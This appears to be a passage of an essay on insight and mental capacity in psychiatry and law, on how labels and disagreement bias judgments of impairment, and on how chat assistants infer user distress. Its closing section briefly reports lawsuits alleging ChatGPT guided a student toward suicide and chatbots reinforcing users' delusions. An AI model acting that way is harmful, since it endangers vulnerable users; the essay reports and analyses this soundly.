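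The scale worked less well in depression and other non-psychotic disorders. Everyone with capacity scored high, but so did more than half of those without it. One depressed woman got full marks on a question about her low mood because she attributed it to an illness. But she saw the illness as a punishment for her guilt, so treating it made no sense to her. Owen and colleagues thought she lacked capacity to decide about medication, which an assessor would have missed by looking only for agreement with the diagnosis.

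Critics suspected that such results are circular, since a scale that gives higher scores for compliance will naturally match a doctor's view of who can decide about treatment. Owen and colleagues checked this in the patients with psychotic and bipolar disorders by testing each part of the scale separately. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen patient with capacity would score higher than one without it, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

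| Part of the insight scale | Chance that the patient with capacity scores higher |
|---|---|
| Relabelling symptoms as abnormal | 0.93 |
| Awareness of illness | 0.91 |
| Compliance with treatment | 0.86 |
| Full scale | 0.94 |

If compliance had produced the result, it should have done best of the three parts, but it came last, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance. This answers the simplest version of the charge, but the definitions also overlap in the capacity interview, where "appreciation" largely means accepting that the information about the illness applies to oneself. A patient who denies being ill therefore tends to do badly on both measures. Owen and colleagues took appreciation to mean the same as the "using" of information that English law requires. That may be right, but they assumed it, so their study can't be evidence for it. They also acknowledge that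 the relabelling score is only as good as the clinician's earlier judgment about what counts as a symptom.

The study has two other limits. Of the 350 people admitted, 84 refused to be interviewed, and those who did not take part were more likely to be refusing treatment, so the study provides the least evidence about the patients whose objections are most disputed. The researchers also judged that 34 of 40 Black African patients lacked capacity, compared with 45 of 106 white European patients. Differences in diagnosis, substance misuse and self-harm accounted for much of this gap, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Owen and colleagues still considered that difference potentially important and couldn't rule out bias in the interviews or the assessment.

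### The Mental Capacity Act 2005

The Act covers England and Wales and doesn't mention insight. It requires everyone to presume that an adult has capacity. Anyone who disputes this must show that the person can't understand, retain, use or weigh the relevant information, or can't communicate a decision, and that an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain is the cause. An unwise decision doesn't by itself show that someone lacks capacity. The Court of Protection hears disputes about people who may lack capacity. In its 2015 case *Wye Valley NHS Trust v Mr B*, the judge wrote that adults with capacity may refuse treatment "regardless of the wisdom or consequences of the decision" and need not justify it to anyone.

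An older version of the test also required patients to believe the information. Parliament left this requirement out, but some judges have since reasoned that people can't use or weigh what they don't believe. Case thinks it should be enough for a patient to understand that other people consider her ill or the risk too high. That seems too generous to someone who understands that her surgeon reports an infection but is certain that the surgeon is an impostor. It would be more useful to ask why she doesn't believe the report and whether any evidence could change her mind.

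### Two patients who played down their problems

JB, a 62-year-old woman with paranoid schizophrenia and diabetes, refused to let surgeons remove her gangrenous right foot. The foot mummified and came off by itself, as 39 Essex Chambers' *Heart of England NHS Foundation Trust v JB* (2014) recounts, and the surgeons then wanted to amputate part of the leg to reduce the risk of infection. JB sometimes agreed but mostly resisted. Her psychiatrist thought she lacked capacity.

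Mr Justice Peter Jackson accepted that JB had no insight into her schizophrenia but ruled that she could decide about her leg. She tended to avoid the subject and minimise the danger, which he described as "understandable human ways of dealing with her predicament". Her case also shows that a patient can comply with treatment without being aware of her illness. She didn't believe she was mentally ill but took her medication to stay out of hospital, according to CASCAIDr's *Heart of England NHS Foundation Trust v JB* (2017).

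The court reached the opposite conclusion in *PH v A Local Authority* (2011). PH had Huntington's disease, which gradually damages the brain. His partner drove him to a residential home under the pretence that he would be there only for a while, and he phoned the police several times asking them to rescue him. Two GPs, a psychiatrist and a social worker all said that he had limited insight, variously into his condition, his care needs, the risks outside or the needs of other residents, and that he minimised his problems. An independent psychiatrist, Dr Rickards, thought that PH had capacity but was so anxious to get home that he found it very hard to mention anything against going. The judge preferred the evidence of the other four professionals to that of Dr Rickards.

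Both patients played down their difficulties, but this counted against only PH. The decisions are still consistent, because JB lacked insight into her schizophrenia but was deciding about her leg, whereas PH was said to lack insight into his own care needs, which he had to weigh in deciding where to live. A doctor had also found that PH's short-term memory was significantly impaired and that he didn't know the date. Case doesn't dispute the outcome, but she objects that nobody defined "insight", which made it hard to tell whether PH couldn't grasp the risks or was avoiding any admission that would help the other side. Someone could have tested this by asking him to give his opponents' arguments for staying, after assuring him that doing so would not count against him.

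Case also describes IA, a man with a head injury and diabetes who appeared to understand and weigh the information and reach a reasoned decision. The Official Solicitor, who represents people in such cases, argued that IA's later failure to stick to that decision consistently showed a lack of insight. Mr Justice Cobb attributed IA's outbursts to frustration with the slow proceedings and found that he had capacity.

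A person's objection can still carry weight after a finding of incapacity. Mr B, the 73-year-old man in the Wye Valley case, was mentally ill and lacked capacity to refuse the amputation that doctors said would save his life, but the judge ruled that they should not operate. UK Human Rights Blog's *Court of Protection upholds the right of a confused, lonely man* (2015) attributes the decision partly to his "fierce independence", which he felt was under attack. His refusal was no longer decisive, but it remained a strong reason against surgery.

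### Must a patient accept the diagnosis?

JB was unaware of one illness, but her decision concerned a different one. Insight and capacity are much harder to separate when a patient refuses treatment for the illness she denies having.

A woman known as QR had schizophrenia, and a treatment order barred her from living alone. Her local authority wanted her to sign a tenancy for a flat with 24-hour support. She had turned down three such flats because she feared some of the other tenants, worried about facing groups of male workers, and disliked the rooms. She also hoped to return to her own council flat. In 2014 the court accepted a psychiatrist's list of eight things she had to understand, including that she needed the support because of her mental illness. Since she didn't believe she was ill, the court found she lacked capacity to decide about the tenancy, although nobody doubted her capacity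 to take part in the court case.

Case points out that QR could understand what the tenancy was for without agreeing that she needed it. There was also evidence that she would probably have made the same choice if she had accepted her diagnosis. This is a serious problem for the decision because the Act requires the impairment to cause the inability to decide. In *Re SB*, a woman with bipolar disorder had some delusional beliefs about her husband and mother, but she also gave a range of rational reasons for ending her pregnancy. A different judge gave those reasons great weight and found that she had capacity.

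In *Starson v. Swayze* (2003), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled by six votes to three that an Ontario board had been wrong to find Scott Starson incapable of deciding about his treatment. Starson, who had bipolar disorder and an exceptional gift for physics, was in a psychiatric hospital after making death threats. He refused medication because he thought it would dull his mind and end his scientific work. The board found him incapable partly because it thought he was in almost total denial of his illness. The majority held that patients don't have to call their condition an illness or agree with the diagnosis, but they must be able to recognise that its symptoms may be affecting them. Starson had admitted that his mind didn't work normally, and the majority thought the board had let its view of his best interests influence its finding.

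After the ruling, Starson remained in hospital without the medication, and by 2005 he was so ill that he had stopped eating. A board again found him incapable, and doctors treated him. This doesn't prove that he lacked capacity in 2003, since people can competently make disastrous choices, but outcomes like this make doctors worry about strictly separating insight from capacity.

In *PBU & NJE v Mental Health Tribunal* (2018), the Supreme Court of Victoria, Australia, considered the cases of two people with schizophrenia who refused electroconvulsive therapy. PBU accepted that he had mental health problems but not that he had schizophrenia. Justice Bell held that a patient can reject a diagnosis and still have capacity. He also held that the legal test is whether people are *able* to weigh the information, not whether they weigh it carefully or sensibly. He reasoned that a stricter test would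 hold people with mental illness to a higher standard than everyone else.

Some psychiatrists were unconvinced. *Insight Under Scrutiny in the Court of Protection* (Gurbai, Fitton and Martin, 2020) quotes Scott and Prowacki, who replied that many clinicians would not accept that someone with no insight into a serious mental illness could have capacity to refuse effective treatment for it. The legal scholar Ian Freckelton welcomed the caution about insight, warning that such notions can bring prejudice and paternalism into decisions without any basis in the statute.

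The Canadian majority's distinction between the name of an illness and its effects is a workable compromise. A patient who says "I don't have schizophrenia, but I stop sleeping and get frightened, and the tablets help a bit" understands enough to weigh the treatment, while one who denies that anything has happened to him may not.

### What English courts mean by "insight"

Gurbai and colleagues searched all 412 published judgments of the Court of Protection from 2007 to 2018 and found 53 in which a patient's insight played a role. None of the 53 defined insight or referred to a scale or test for measuring it. Schizophrenia appeared in a fifth of these cases but only 5% of a random sample of the court's judgments.

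The researchers inferred the meaning of "insight" from how witnesses and judges used the word. A person said to lack insight might have rejected a diagnosis, or failed to understand an impairment, recognise a risk, see a need for care or appreciate the value of treatment. Someone could easily have one of these problems without the others. Rejecting a diagnosis is a disagreement with a doctor, while an unrecognised risk may be a matter of fact. In one case, a woman insisted that she never walked in the road, and her carers could check by watching her.

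Courts also differed in what they inferred from lack of insight. Several judgments mentioned it alongside incapacity without explaining how the two were connected. In a 2017 judgment, a psychiatrist reasoned that SL's schizophrenia caused her lack of insight, which made her reject what he told her about her earlier self-neglect, and that she therefore couldn't weigh that information. This reasoning is at least explicit enough to challenge. Its strength depends on whether there was good evidence of the self-neglect, such as her weight loss, apart from the diagnosis she disputed.

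In October 2018 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance for health services in England, told practitioners to do four things:

1. remember that a person described as lacking insight may still have capacity;
2. treat insight and capacity as distinct concepts;
3. record what they mean by insight;
4. record how they think it affects the person's capacity.

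Gurbai and colleagues found no case that clearly met all four demands, mainly because hardly anyone explained what they meant by insight. NICE published its guidance only two days before the last of the judgments, so the courts weren't ignoring it. The survey covers only published judgments, and some expert reports may have contained definitions that the judges left out.

Outside court, whether anyone assesses a patient's capacity often depends on whether the patient refuses. Case cites evidence given to a House of Lords committee in 2013 that hospitals tended to assess capacity only when patients refused treatment. In a 2012 study of hospital discharges, assessors who disagreed with patients' decisions tended to see those patients as lacking insight, and therefore capacity. When staff assess only patients who refuse, they overlook impaired patients who agree, including any who would have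 refused if they had understood. They also never find out how often patients who agree would fail the same assessment, so they can't tell how strongly refusal is linked to incapacity.

### When a patient's will and preference diverge

In *Insight and involuntary care*, the psychiatrist Colm McDonald (2025) defends a narrower form of the concept of lack of insight. He would replace the term with "unaware of illness" and use it to justify involuntary care only in psychotic disorders. People with these disorders make up over 80% of the roughly 2,500 people who receive such care in Ireland each year. He accepts that judgments of insight are "inherently value laden" and open to challenge.

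McDonald also argues that treatment without consent isn't always against a patient's will. He distinguishes *will*, a person's deeply held and stable values, from *preference*, what the person wants now. In his example, John has wanted to be a doctor since his teens and has finished three years of medical school. At 23 he stops taking lithium, becomes manic and drops out to become a famous musician. Doctors treat him despite his loud objections. Four weeks later he has recovered, and he later passes his exams. McDonald concludes that the doctors acted against John's preference but in keeping with his will.

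The argument resembles the one that Isaiah Berlin attacked, in which others override someone in the name of a "real self". McDonald answers this objection better than most, because he infers John's will from what John said and did over years of good health, which other people can check. But John also said, while he was well, that lithium left him emotionally dulled. His doubt about the drug belongs to his will as much as his medical ambitions do. A doctor who counted only the ambitions would be choosing the parts of John's will that favoured treatment.

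Some patients recover fully, hear the evidence and still refuse preventive drugs, even after several relapses. McDonald says that these patients have capacity, that their refusal can express their sustained will, and that doctors should not force treatment on them to prevent another relapse. Patients can also record their wishes in an advance directive while they are well, and may even ask doctors to overrule their later objections. Irish law doesn't require a capacity assessment first, and McDonald worries that someone who was already unaware of being ill could use such a directive to block treatment.

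### Credibility and prejudice

Patients may also lose credibility on matters unrelated to their illness. The philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced the term *epistemic injustice* in 2007 for a wrong done to people as knowers. One form, *testimonial injustice*, occurs when a listener gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice against a group the speaker belongs to. In Fricker's example, a white police officer stops a black driver and doesn't believe that the driver owns the car.

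Crichton, Carel and Kidd (2017), in *Epistemic injustice in psychiatry*, argue that psychiatric patients are especially vulnerable to being unfairly disbelieved. They describe a young man on a ward in Munich who said he was related to the Soviet leader. The consultant took this for a grandiose delusion and evidence of psychosis, but it was true. In another case, psychiatrists detained a former nun who had filled her house with smoke by burning incense against evil spirits. A tribunal released her because her beliefs fitted her religion and staff had seen no psychotic symptoms during a week on the ward. Crichton and colleagues want doctors to believe patients unless they have good reason not to.

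The Munich consultant's doubt was reasonable, because very few people are related to a head of state, and on an acute ward a delusion may well be the more likely explanation. But he was wrong to treat the claim as a symptom without checking it. It could be evidence of psychosis only if it was false, and a call to the family might have settled whether it was.

Kious, Lewis and Kim (2023), in *Epistemic injustice and the psychiatrist*, reply to such critics that psychiatrists already have a duty to regard patients as trustworthy, except in special circumstances. They argue that discounting what a patient says can be warranted when illness has made the patient unreliable, and that many supposed injustices are simply cases of poor care. They advise psychiatrists to resist calls to change their practice because they think such changes could harm patients. Radoilska and Foreman (2023), in *Epistemic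 justice is both a legitimate and an integral goal of psychiatry*, answer that Kious and colleagues confuse fairness to patients as knowers with a wider campaign for social justice.

The critics' case needs better evidence. Nielsen, Nordgaard and Henriksen (2025), in *Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare*, found no study measuring how common epistemic injustice is in medicine. They argue that a mistake like the one in Munich may involve no prejudice at all, and that psychosis, delirium and dementia do reduce some people's ability to give reliable testimony. They also warn that if a patient's feeling of being wronged is enough to establish an injustice, the charge cannot be disproved. Nothing a psychiatrist said in response to an accusation of prejudice could then count in their favour, just as nothing a patient says can when they are accused of lacking insight.

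None of this helps if the psychiatrists are serving a government that wants the patient silenced. From the 1960s, Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed some political dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia", an illness that supposedly developed so slowly that a person could seem well for years. They counted the belief that society needed reform as a possible symptom. In 1969 a panel in Tashkent found General Pyotr Grigorenko, a critic of the regime, to be sane. Psychiatrists at the Serbsky Institute in Moscow overruled it, and the authorities held him in psychiatric hospitals until 1974. In 1979, when he was living in the United States, psychiatrists there examined him and found no evidence that he had ever been mentally ill.

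## Why people see bias or illness in those who disagree, and how the accused react

The consultant in Munich who mistook a true family story for a delusion heard it on a psychiatric ward, where he expected delusions. Psychologists have tested how much such expectations change how people judge others, and whether disagreement alone can have a similar effect. They have also studied how the people being judged react, which depends partly on how they are treated.

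### Diagnosing a healthy man

In 1968 the psychologist Maurice Temerlin had an actor play a mentally healthy mathematician in a recorded interview. The character had read a book about psychology and wanted to discuss it. Temerlin played the recording to 25 psychiatrists, 25 clinical psychologists and 45 graduate students in clinical psychology. Beforehand, they heard an eminent member of their profession remark that the man looked neurotic but was actually psychotic. According to Themantic Education, a teaching site, 60% of the psychiatrists, 28% of the psychologists and 11% of the students diagnosed psychosis. Nobody in the control groups, which didn't hear the remark, did.

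The sample is too small to show how often psychiatrists make this mistake, since 15 out of 25 is compatible with a true rate between about 39% and 79%. But the difference from the control groups is too large to be explained by chance.

The listeners reasonably took a respected colleague's opinion into account, but a third doctor would probably mistake their diagnoses for separate opinions. Fifteen psychiatrists who diagnose psychosis because they all heard the same remark add very little evidence beyond the remark itself. A second opinion is independent evidence of impairment only if the second doctor reached it without relying on the first.

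In *A Patient by Any Other Name*, Langer and Abelson (1974) showed 40 clinicians the same videotaped interview with a man who had recently applied for a job. They told half the clinicians that he was a job applicant and half that he was a patient. Behaviour therapists, who concentrate on what people do rather than on hidden conflicts, thought him fairly well adjusted either way. Clinicians with a more traditional, psychoanalytic training thought him significantly more disturbed when he was called a patient. With only about ten clinicians for each combination of training and label, the contrast between the two schools is less certain than the effect of the label on the traditional clinicians.

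Those clinicians have a partial defence, because patients are more likely to be disturbed than job applicants are. Under Bayes' rule, the label should change their estimate of whether the man is ill whenever the interview leaves room for doubt. But it shouldn't change how they describe the tape. Some of the traditional clinicians who were told he was an applicant called him candid, and some who were told he was a patient called him defensive, though they all watched the same tape. A clinician who then cites his defensiveness as evidence of illness counts the label twice, once in the estimate and again in the description.

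Spending more time with someone may not correct a wrong label. Langer and Abelson cite a 1970 study of simulated job interviews that lasted 10, 20 or 30 minutes. The researchers led interviewers to expect either a warm or a cold person. This expectation affected the interviewers' later ratings, but the length of the interview did not. Even the longest interview was short compared with months of therapy.

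Labels can also be subtler than "patient". In a much larger and more recent experiment, Anna Goddu and colleagues gave 413 medical students and residents one of two chart notes about the same imaginary man with sickle cell disease, which causes attacks of severe pain. One note said that his usual medication at home had not relieved the pain. The other said that narcotics had failed to help and described them as drugs "he says he has already taken", which casts doubt on his account without giving a reason. Readers of the second note thought worse of him and treated his pain less aggressively, as Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Words Matter* reports. This was true even of those who recognised the language as stigmatising.

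None of the men in these experiments disputed a diagnosis, so the results show that a label can change how professionals see ordinary behaviour, but not how they would treat an objection to the label. Writers have often turned to a more famous study for evidence of that.

### Rosenhan's pseudopatients

In January 1973 the Stanford psychologist David Rosenhan reported in *Science* that eight healthy people had gone to 12 mental hospitals complaining of voices that said "hollow", "empty" and "thud". Scull (2020) recounts in *How a fraudulent experiment set psychiatry back decades* that the hospitals admitted all of them and diagnosed schizophrenia in all but one case. Rosenhan wrote that the pseudopatients then behaved normally and said the voices had stopped, but stayed in hospital for 19 days on average. When one of them took notes, a nurse recorded "writing behavior", which Rosenhan presented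 as an example of staff treating normal behavior as a sign of illness.

Rosenhan also described a follow-up in which he warned one hospital that pseudopatients would soon try to get in. Staff rated how likely each new patient was to be a pseudopatient on a ten-point scale, according to Simply Psychology's *Rosenhan (1973) Experiment*. At least one staff member was confident that 41 of 193 patients were fakes, although Rosenhan said he had sent nobody. If that is true, expecting healthy people distorted the staff's judgment much as expecting illness had in the original study.

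Psychiatrists objected within months. Spitzer (1976), who later led the revision of the American diagnostic manual, argued that hearing voices is a good reason to suspect psychosis, and that deceiving a doctor about symptoms doesn't show that diagnosis is worthless. He also noted that the hospitals discharged the pseudopatients as "in remission", a label they rarely gave real patients, so the staff had apparently noticed that nothing was wrong with them. Ruscio (2015), in *Rosenhan Pseudopatient Study*, adds that Rosenhan relied on anecdotes when he should have made comparisons. For instance, he concluded from one case note about a patient's mixed feelings in close relationships that bias alone had led the writer to see them.

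The journalist Susannah Cahalan later found far more serious problems, which she describes in *The Great Pretender* (2019). According to the hospital's record, when Rosenhan was admitted he told the doctor much more than his paper described, including that he had put copper pots over his ears to keep out the noises and had thought about suicide. Cahalan could trace only one of the other seven pseudopatients. She also found a ninth, who had liked his hospital and whose results Rosenhan had left out. Scull, a historian of psychiatry, calls the study "one of the greatest scientific frauds of recent history".

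Given what Rosenhan apparently told his doctors, they were right to admit him. The story about the notes might still be true, but it depends on Rosenhan's word, so I would give it no weight as evidence. That is awkward because his paper, Scull (2023) argues in *Rosenhan revisited*, helped persuade the American Psychiatric Association to rewrite its manual. *Truth about psychiatric diagnosis* (2023), a blog post replying to Scull, accepts that Rosenhan embellished his results but points out that this doesn't make psychiatric diagnosis objective. That seems fair, and the experiments by Temerlin and by Langer and Abelson don't depend on Rosenhan's honesty.

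### Why dissenters seem biased

People can come to distrust someone merely for disagreeing with them, even if that person carries no label. Psychologists attribute this partly to *naive realism*, the belief that one sees things as they are. People who believe this expect anyone reasonable and well informed to agree with them. When someone doesn't, they may first assume the person lacks information and try to provide it. If the disagreement continues, they conclude that the person is irrational or biased.

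An adviser who explains the risks of resigning to someone, only to have the advice rejected again, may conclude that the person isn't ignorant of the risks and so must have impaired judgment. This reasoning overlooks that the adviser may be wrong, or that the person may understand the risks but care less about them than the adviser does.

In 2002, Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross described a related tendency, the *bias blind spot*. Stanford students and travellers at San Francisco airport tended to rate themselves as less susceptible than others to various biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. In a follow-up, the researchers told students who had rated themselves above average on desirable qualities that most people do this. Only about a quarter then admitted that their ratings had been too favourable.

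The main finding held up in three preregistered experiments that Chandrashekar and colleagues published in 2021. On average, the 969 participants rated themselves as less prone to bias than others, by about one standard deviation. Some of them were presumably right about themselves. The finding describes the group, so it doesn't show which of two people in an argument is the biased one.

In the 2007 review *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, Pronin attributes the blind spot to naive realism and to how people look for bias in themselves. They examine their own thoughts and motives, but bias mostly works unconsciously, so they find nothing and conclude that they are being objective. They can't examine other people's thoughts, so they judge others by their words and actions. A doctor who examines her motives and finds only concern for her patient may be right about her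 motives and still have misjudged the patient.

Knowing about a bias doesn't seem to help much. Frantz's *I AM Being Fair* reports three studies of how people see conflicts between others. Participants thought their own view was fair and unaffected by whom they liked, and that those who disagreed were biased. Even when Frantz led participants to favour a person they liked, they reported no such influence. In the last study, she explained the effect and asked participants to correct for it, but they failed even though it was obvious what she wanted them to do.

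People who have reason to suspect bias in others may also overestimate it. Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich reported in 1999 that married people expected their spouses to claim too much credit for the good things in the marriage and too little blame for the bad, but the spouses were less self-serving than expected. Sherman, Nelson and Ross found in *Naïve Realism and Affirmative Action* (2003) that the two sides in that dispute were more similar than they believed.

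### From disagreement to hostility

Kennedy and Pronin (2008), in *When disagreement gets ugly*, studied how people act on this suspicion. In their first set of experiments, described in Psychology in Action's *Biased About Biases*, participants read a university president's explanation of her position on affirmative action. The more they disagreed with her, the more biased they thought she was. Kennedy and Pronin also varied how extreme her position was, but this had no significant effect, so the participants were reacting to the distance between her opinion and their own.

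Someone with good reason to be confident of an answer also has some reason to suspect bias in anyone who rejects it. But the suspicion can't be better justified than the confidence it rests on, and the other person can reason the same way. If both conclude from the disagreement that the other is biased, neither has learned much from it.

Kennedy and Pronin next asked participants how they would deal with a US senator who opposed them on an issue they cared about. A psychological profile described the senator as either prone to bias or relatively objective. Most participants preferred to cooperate in both cases, but those who read that the senator was prone to bias were more willing to compete, for instance by attacking the senator's credibility instead of listening. Since only the profile differed, this is good evidence that perceived bias makes people more hostile.

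In the last experiment, participants thought an opponent who used competitive tactics was more biased than one who cooperated. They were also less hopeful of settling the disagreement with the competitive opponent and more inclined to respond aggressively. Kennedy and Pronin concluded that disputes can turn into a "bias-perception conflict spiral", in which each side's response to the other's supposed bias looks like bias to the other.

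Kennedy and Pronin tested the steps separately, and participants mostly reported what they *would* do, so the experiments don't show how often real disputes go through the full cycle. The participants also had no power over the president or the senator, whereas a doctor often has some over a patient. When a patient responds to suspicion with anger, the doctor can record the anger as a symptom, but the patient has no similar way to record the doctor's behaviour. Something similar may happen when a chat assistant tells an annoyed user to calm down.

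### Therapists who provoke resistance

Freud traced patients' resistance to repression. Patterson and Forgatch (1985), in *Therapist Behavior as a Determinant for Client Noncompliance*, looked for its cause in what the therapist had just done. Their clients were parents learning to manage difficult children. In a first study, the researchers coded videotaped sessions moment by moment. Parents became more likely to resist after the therapist taught or confronted them, and less likely after the therapist supported them or helped them to talk.

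On its own, this finding could instead mean that therapists start to lecture when they sense that a client is about to refuse. So in a second study, the therapists changed their behaviour on purpose. They alternated twice between their usual approach (A) and more teaching and confronting (B), which is called an ABAB design. If resistance rises in both B phases and falls in between, a fixed trait of the client can't explain the pattern, because the client stays the same. Resistance did rise when the therapists taught and confronted.

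A design like this can give convincing evidence about a few people, but little evidence about how large the effect would be in others. It also doesn't show that resistance comes only from therapists. *A functional analysis of resistance during parent training therapy* (Patterson and Chamberlain, 1994), a later review, covered the treatment of 70 children. Parents again resisted immediately after therapists tried to change their behavior, but parents with psychological problems of their own also resisted more. The parents' resistance in turn changed how the therapists behaved. A therapist who has met a lot of resistance may therefore treat a client differently without having decided to.

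Teaching may also be worthwhile even if it meets some resistance. Parents can't learn a new way of handling tantrums if nobody tells them about it, and in the families Patterson and Chamberlain studied, resistance fell as the parents' discipline improved.

### Confronting problem drinkers

In the late twentieth century, many American addiction counsellors believed that drinkers were in denial and that counsellors had to break it down. William Miller, a psychologist in New Mexico, came to doubt this after supervising nine counsellors who were delivering the same behavioural treatment. Supervisors' rankings of the counsellors' empathy accounted for about two thirds of the variation in clients' drinking six months later, as Miller and Rose recall in *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* (2009). With only nine counsellors, that figure could easily be too high.

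Miller later developed *motivational interviewing*, in which the counsellor asks questions and reflects back what clients say, so that clients make the case for change themselves. He assumed that most people with a drinking problem are ambivalent about their drinking. When they defend it, they are voicing one side of that ambivalence, and practitioners now call such statements "sustain talk". If the counsellor argues for the other side, the client is left to defend the drinking and may become more attached to it as a result. On this view, the counsellor should change approach when resistance rises.

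Miller, Benefield and Tonigan (1993), in *Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking*, compared confrontational and client-centred counselling. They randomly assigned 42 problem drinkers to an immediate two-session check-up in one of the two styles or to a waiting list. The same counsellors delivered both styles, so differences between counsellors can't explain the results. Clients in the confrontational sessions resisted significantly more. According to Miller and Rose, clients in the client-centred sessions voiced about half as much resistance and twice as many arguments for change.

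The results for drinking are less clear. As a group, clients cut their drinking by 57% within six weeks and kept this up for a year, and the two styles did not differ in their overall effect. Miller and his colleagues also found that the more a counsellor confronted a client, the more that client was drinking a year later (a correlation of 0.65). Even if all 42 clients contributed to this figure, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.43 to 0.80. The correlation also can't show that confrontation made people drink. Counsellors may have confronted the clients who seemed least willing to stop, and whatever made those clients seem unwilling may also have kept them drinking.

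Resistance in the sessions also predicted drinking. Some clients may have been telling the truth about their intentions, so this doesn't necessarily show that resistance was harmful. A man who says he has no intention of giving up beer, and then keeps drinking it, has predicted his own behaviour accurately. His counsellor might reasonably think he is damaging himself, but would have learned less from him if he had been more agreeable.

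Miller and Rose also describe a trial in which motivational interviewing failed to improve drug treatment. The linguist Paul Amrhein measured how strongly clients committed to giving up drugs at each stage of the session. Among the 72% who did well, commitment rose steadily. Among the rest, it fell when the therapist presented feedback on their drug use, and again at the end when the therapist asked for a plan. The treatment manual, which Miller had written, required therapists to complete both steps in one session whatever the client said. Miller and Rose think this made the therapists disregard resistance when they should have slowed down. The two groups had started with similar drug use and motivation, which supports this explanation, but Miller and Rose arrived at it only after the trial had failed.

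Miller founded motivational interviewing, so his account of it deserves some caution, though he and Rose are open about its failures. In Project MATCH, a trial with 1,726 clients, four sessions based on the method did about as well as two other treatments lasting 12 sessions. The shorter treatment saved time, but the result doesn't suggest that provoking less resistance produces much better outcomes.

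Another reason for caution is that a counsellor usually begins a motivational interview with a view about which change would be good, and a client may stop arguing even though her objections haven't been answered. Suppose the assistant that advised the user to wait before resigning had warmly reflected her frustration and asked what she still liked about her job. She might well have protested less, but the assistant would still not have checked whether her eight months' savings were enough. If its advice was wrong, she would still have lost the other job by following it.

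### How much comes from the person

A larger experiment more clearly separates the judge's contribution from the person's. Besser and Zeigler-Hill (2026), in *Recognition and Resistance in Early Psychotherapeutic Encounters*, asked 972 adults in Israel to imagine telling a psychologist that people never truly see or appreciate them. Half then read a reply that called their reactions understandable and proposed exploring them together. The other half read a reply saying that they reacted with "excessive intensity", became defensive, and had to "stop automatically justifying it". Under the second reply, any protest the person made would already count as part of the problem.

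Everyone had imagined saying the same thing, but those who read the challenging reply reported more anger and a stronger sense that their freedom was threatened. The difference was about two thirds of a standard deviation. They were also less willing to continue with the psychologist. Yet they found the psychologist about as credible as the other group did and expected as much benefit from the therapy. People can evidently resent how someone speaks to them without thinking the advice is bad, so a judge shouldn't assume that an angry patient has rejected the advice.

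Besser and Zeigler-Hill also measured narcissistic rivalry, a tendency to protect one's status by putting others down. People who scored higher resisted more whichever reply they read, and the challenging reply raised resistance about as much in them as in everyone else. The participants only imagined a session. The replies also differed in several ways at once, so the study can't show whether the blame, the bluntness or the lack of sympathy raised resistance most.

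Suppose impairment and confrontation add up in the same way, and that users get angry with an assistant at the following (invented) rates.

| How the assistant replies | Unimpaired users who get angry | Impaired users who get angry | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers their reasons | 10% | 30% | 3 |
| Attributes their reasons to burnout | 50% | 70% | 1.4 |

Impairment makes anger 20 percentage points more common in both rows, but anger is much weaker evidence of impairment in the second row. If 5% of users are impaired, an angry user has a 13.6% chance of being impaired if the assistant answered her reasons, and a 6.9% chance if it attributed them to burnout.

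The assistant will misjudge users if it learns how often anger indicates impairment from conversations where it answers their reasons, then applies that rate to conversations where it doesn't. Out of 1,000 users, 110 get angry when it answers their reasons and 510 when it doesn't, so its own manner produces most of the apparent symptoms in the second case. In the first case, 13.6% of the angry users are impaired. At that rate, the assistant would expect about 70 impaired users among the 510, but only 50 of the 1,000 are impaired at all, and 35 of those are angry.

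Confrontation could in principle be more revealing than this if impaired people reacted to it far more strongly than others. Some evidence suggests that people differ in how well they tolerate direction. *Reactance level* (2011), a meta-analysis, reports that highly resistant patients respond best to nondirective treatment, with a large effect (0.82 standard deviations). But resistance is not the same as impairment, and anyone who wants to use confrontation as a test would first have to show that it distinguishes impaired people from those who merely dislike being pushed.

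To find out how much of a reaction the judge causes, someone has to change only what the judge does. The assistant could try this on a small scale by dropping the subject of burnout for a few messages and answering what the user says about her savings and the date she needs the letter. If her anger fades, it was probably a response to the assistant. She might still be impaired, since people with real burnout also dislike being lectured, but the assistant would have to stop citing her anger as a sign of impairment. If she stays furious at everyone, including a friend who agrees with her, her anger is better evidence about her condition.

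The content of her objection is a separate matter from her tone. How the assistant speaks to her may well affect her tone, but it doesn't change her savings balance, and she may still want the letter after she has calmed down.

In ordinary practice, clinicians seldom compare how similar patients respond to different approaches. A clinician who confronts every patient sees only how patients react to confrontation, and may sincerely report that people with the illness are hostile. A gentler colleague could see the same kind of patients and describe them as reasonable. Exchanging a few patients at random between the two could help show how much of the hostility is a reaction to being confronted.

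## How chat assistants infer distress from what users write

AI companies try to infer from what a user types whether the user is in distress, and their assistants reply differently when the text seems to indicate it. A chat assistant usually has no other evidence, whereas a clinician who suspects that a patient is ill can examine the patient, phone a relative or order a blood test.

When a user sends a message, the assistant or a *classifier*, a small AI model that sorts text into categories, infers something about the user's state. The company's software may then pass the message to another model or attach an instruction that the user didn't write. As a result, the user gets a different reply from the one she would otherwise have had. She often can't tell that this has happened or, if the reply doesn't suit her situation, which step went wrong.

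### Why companies look for distress

The family of an American high school student who died by suicide has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT guided him to it, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. In November 2025 two legal organisations filed seven lawsuits against the company. Researchers also worry about delusional spirals, in which a user becomes more convinced of a strange belief as a chatbot agrees with it and elaborates on it. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) describes cases in people with earlier psychotic or mood disorders, stimulant use, isolation or lost sleep, but also in people with no psychiatric history.

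In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, some of whom are also in the first group, write messages that explicitly indicate suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% comes to about 560,000 people.

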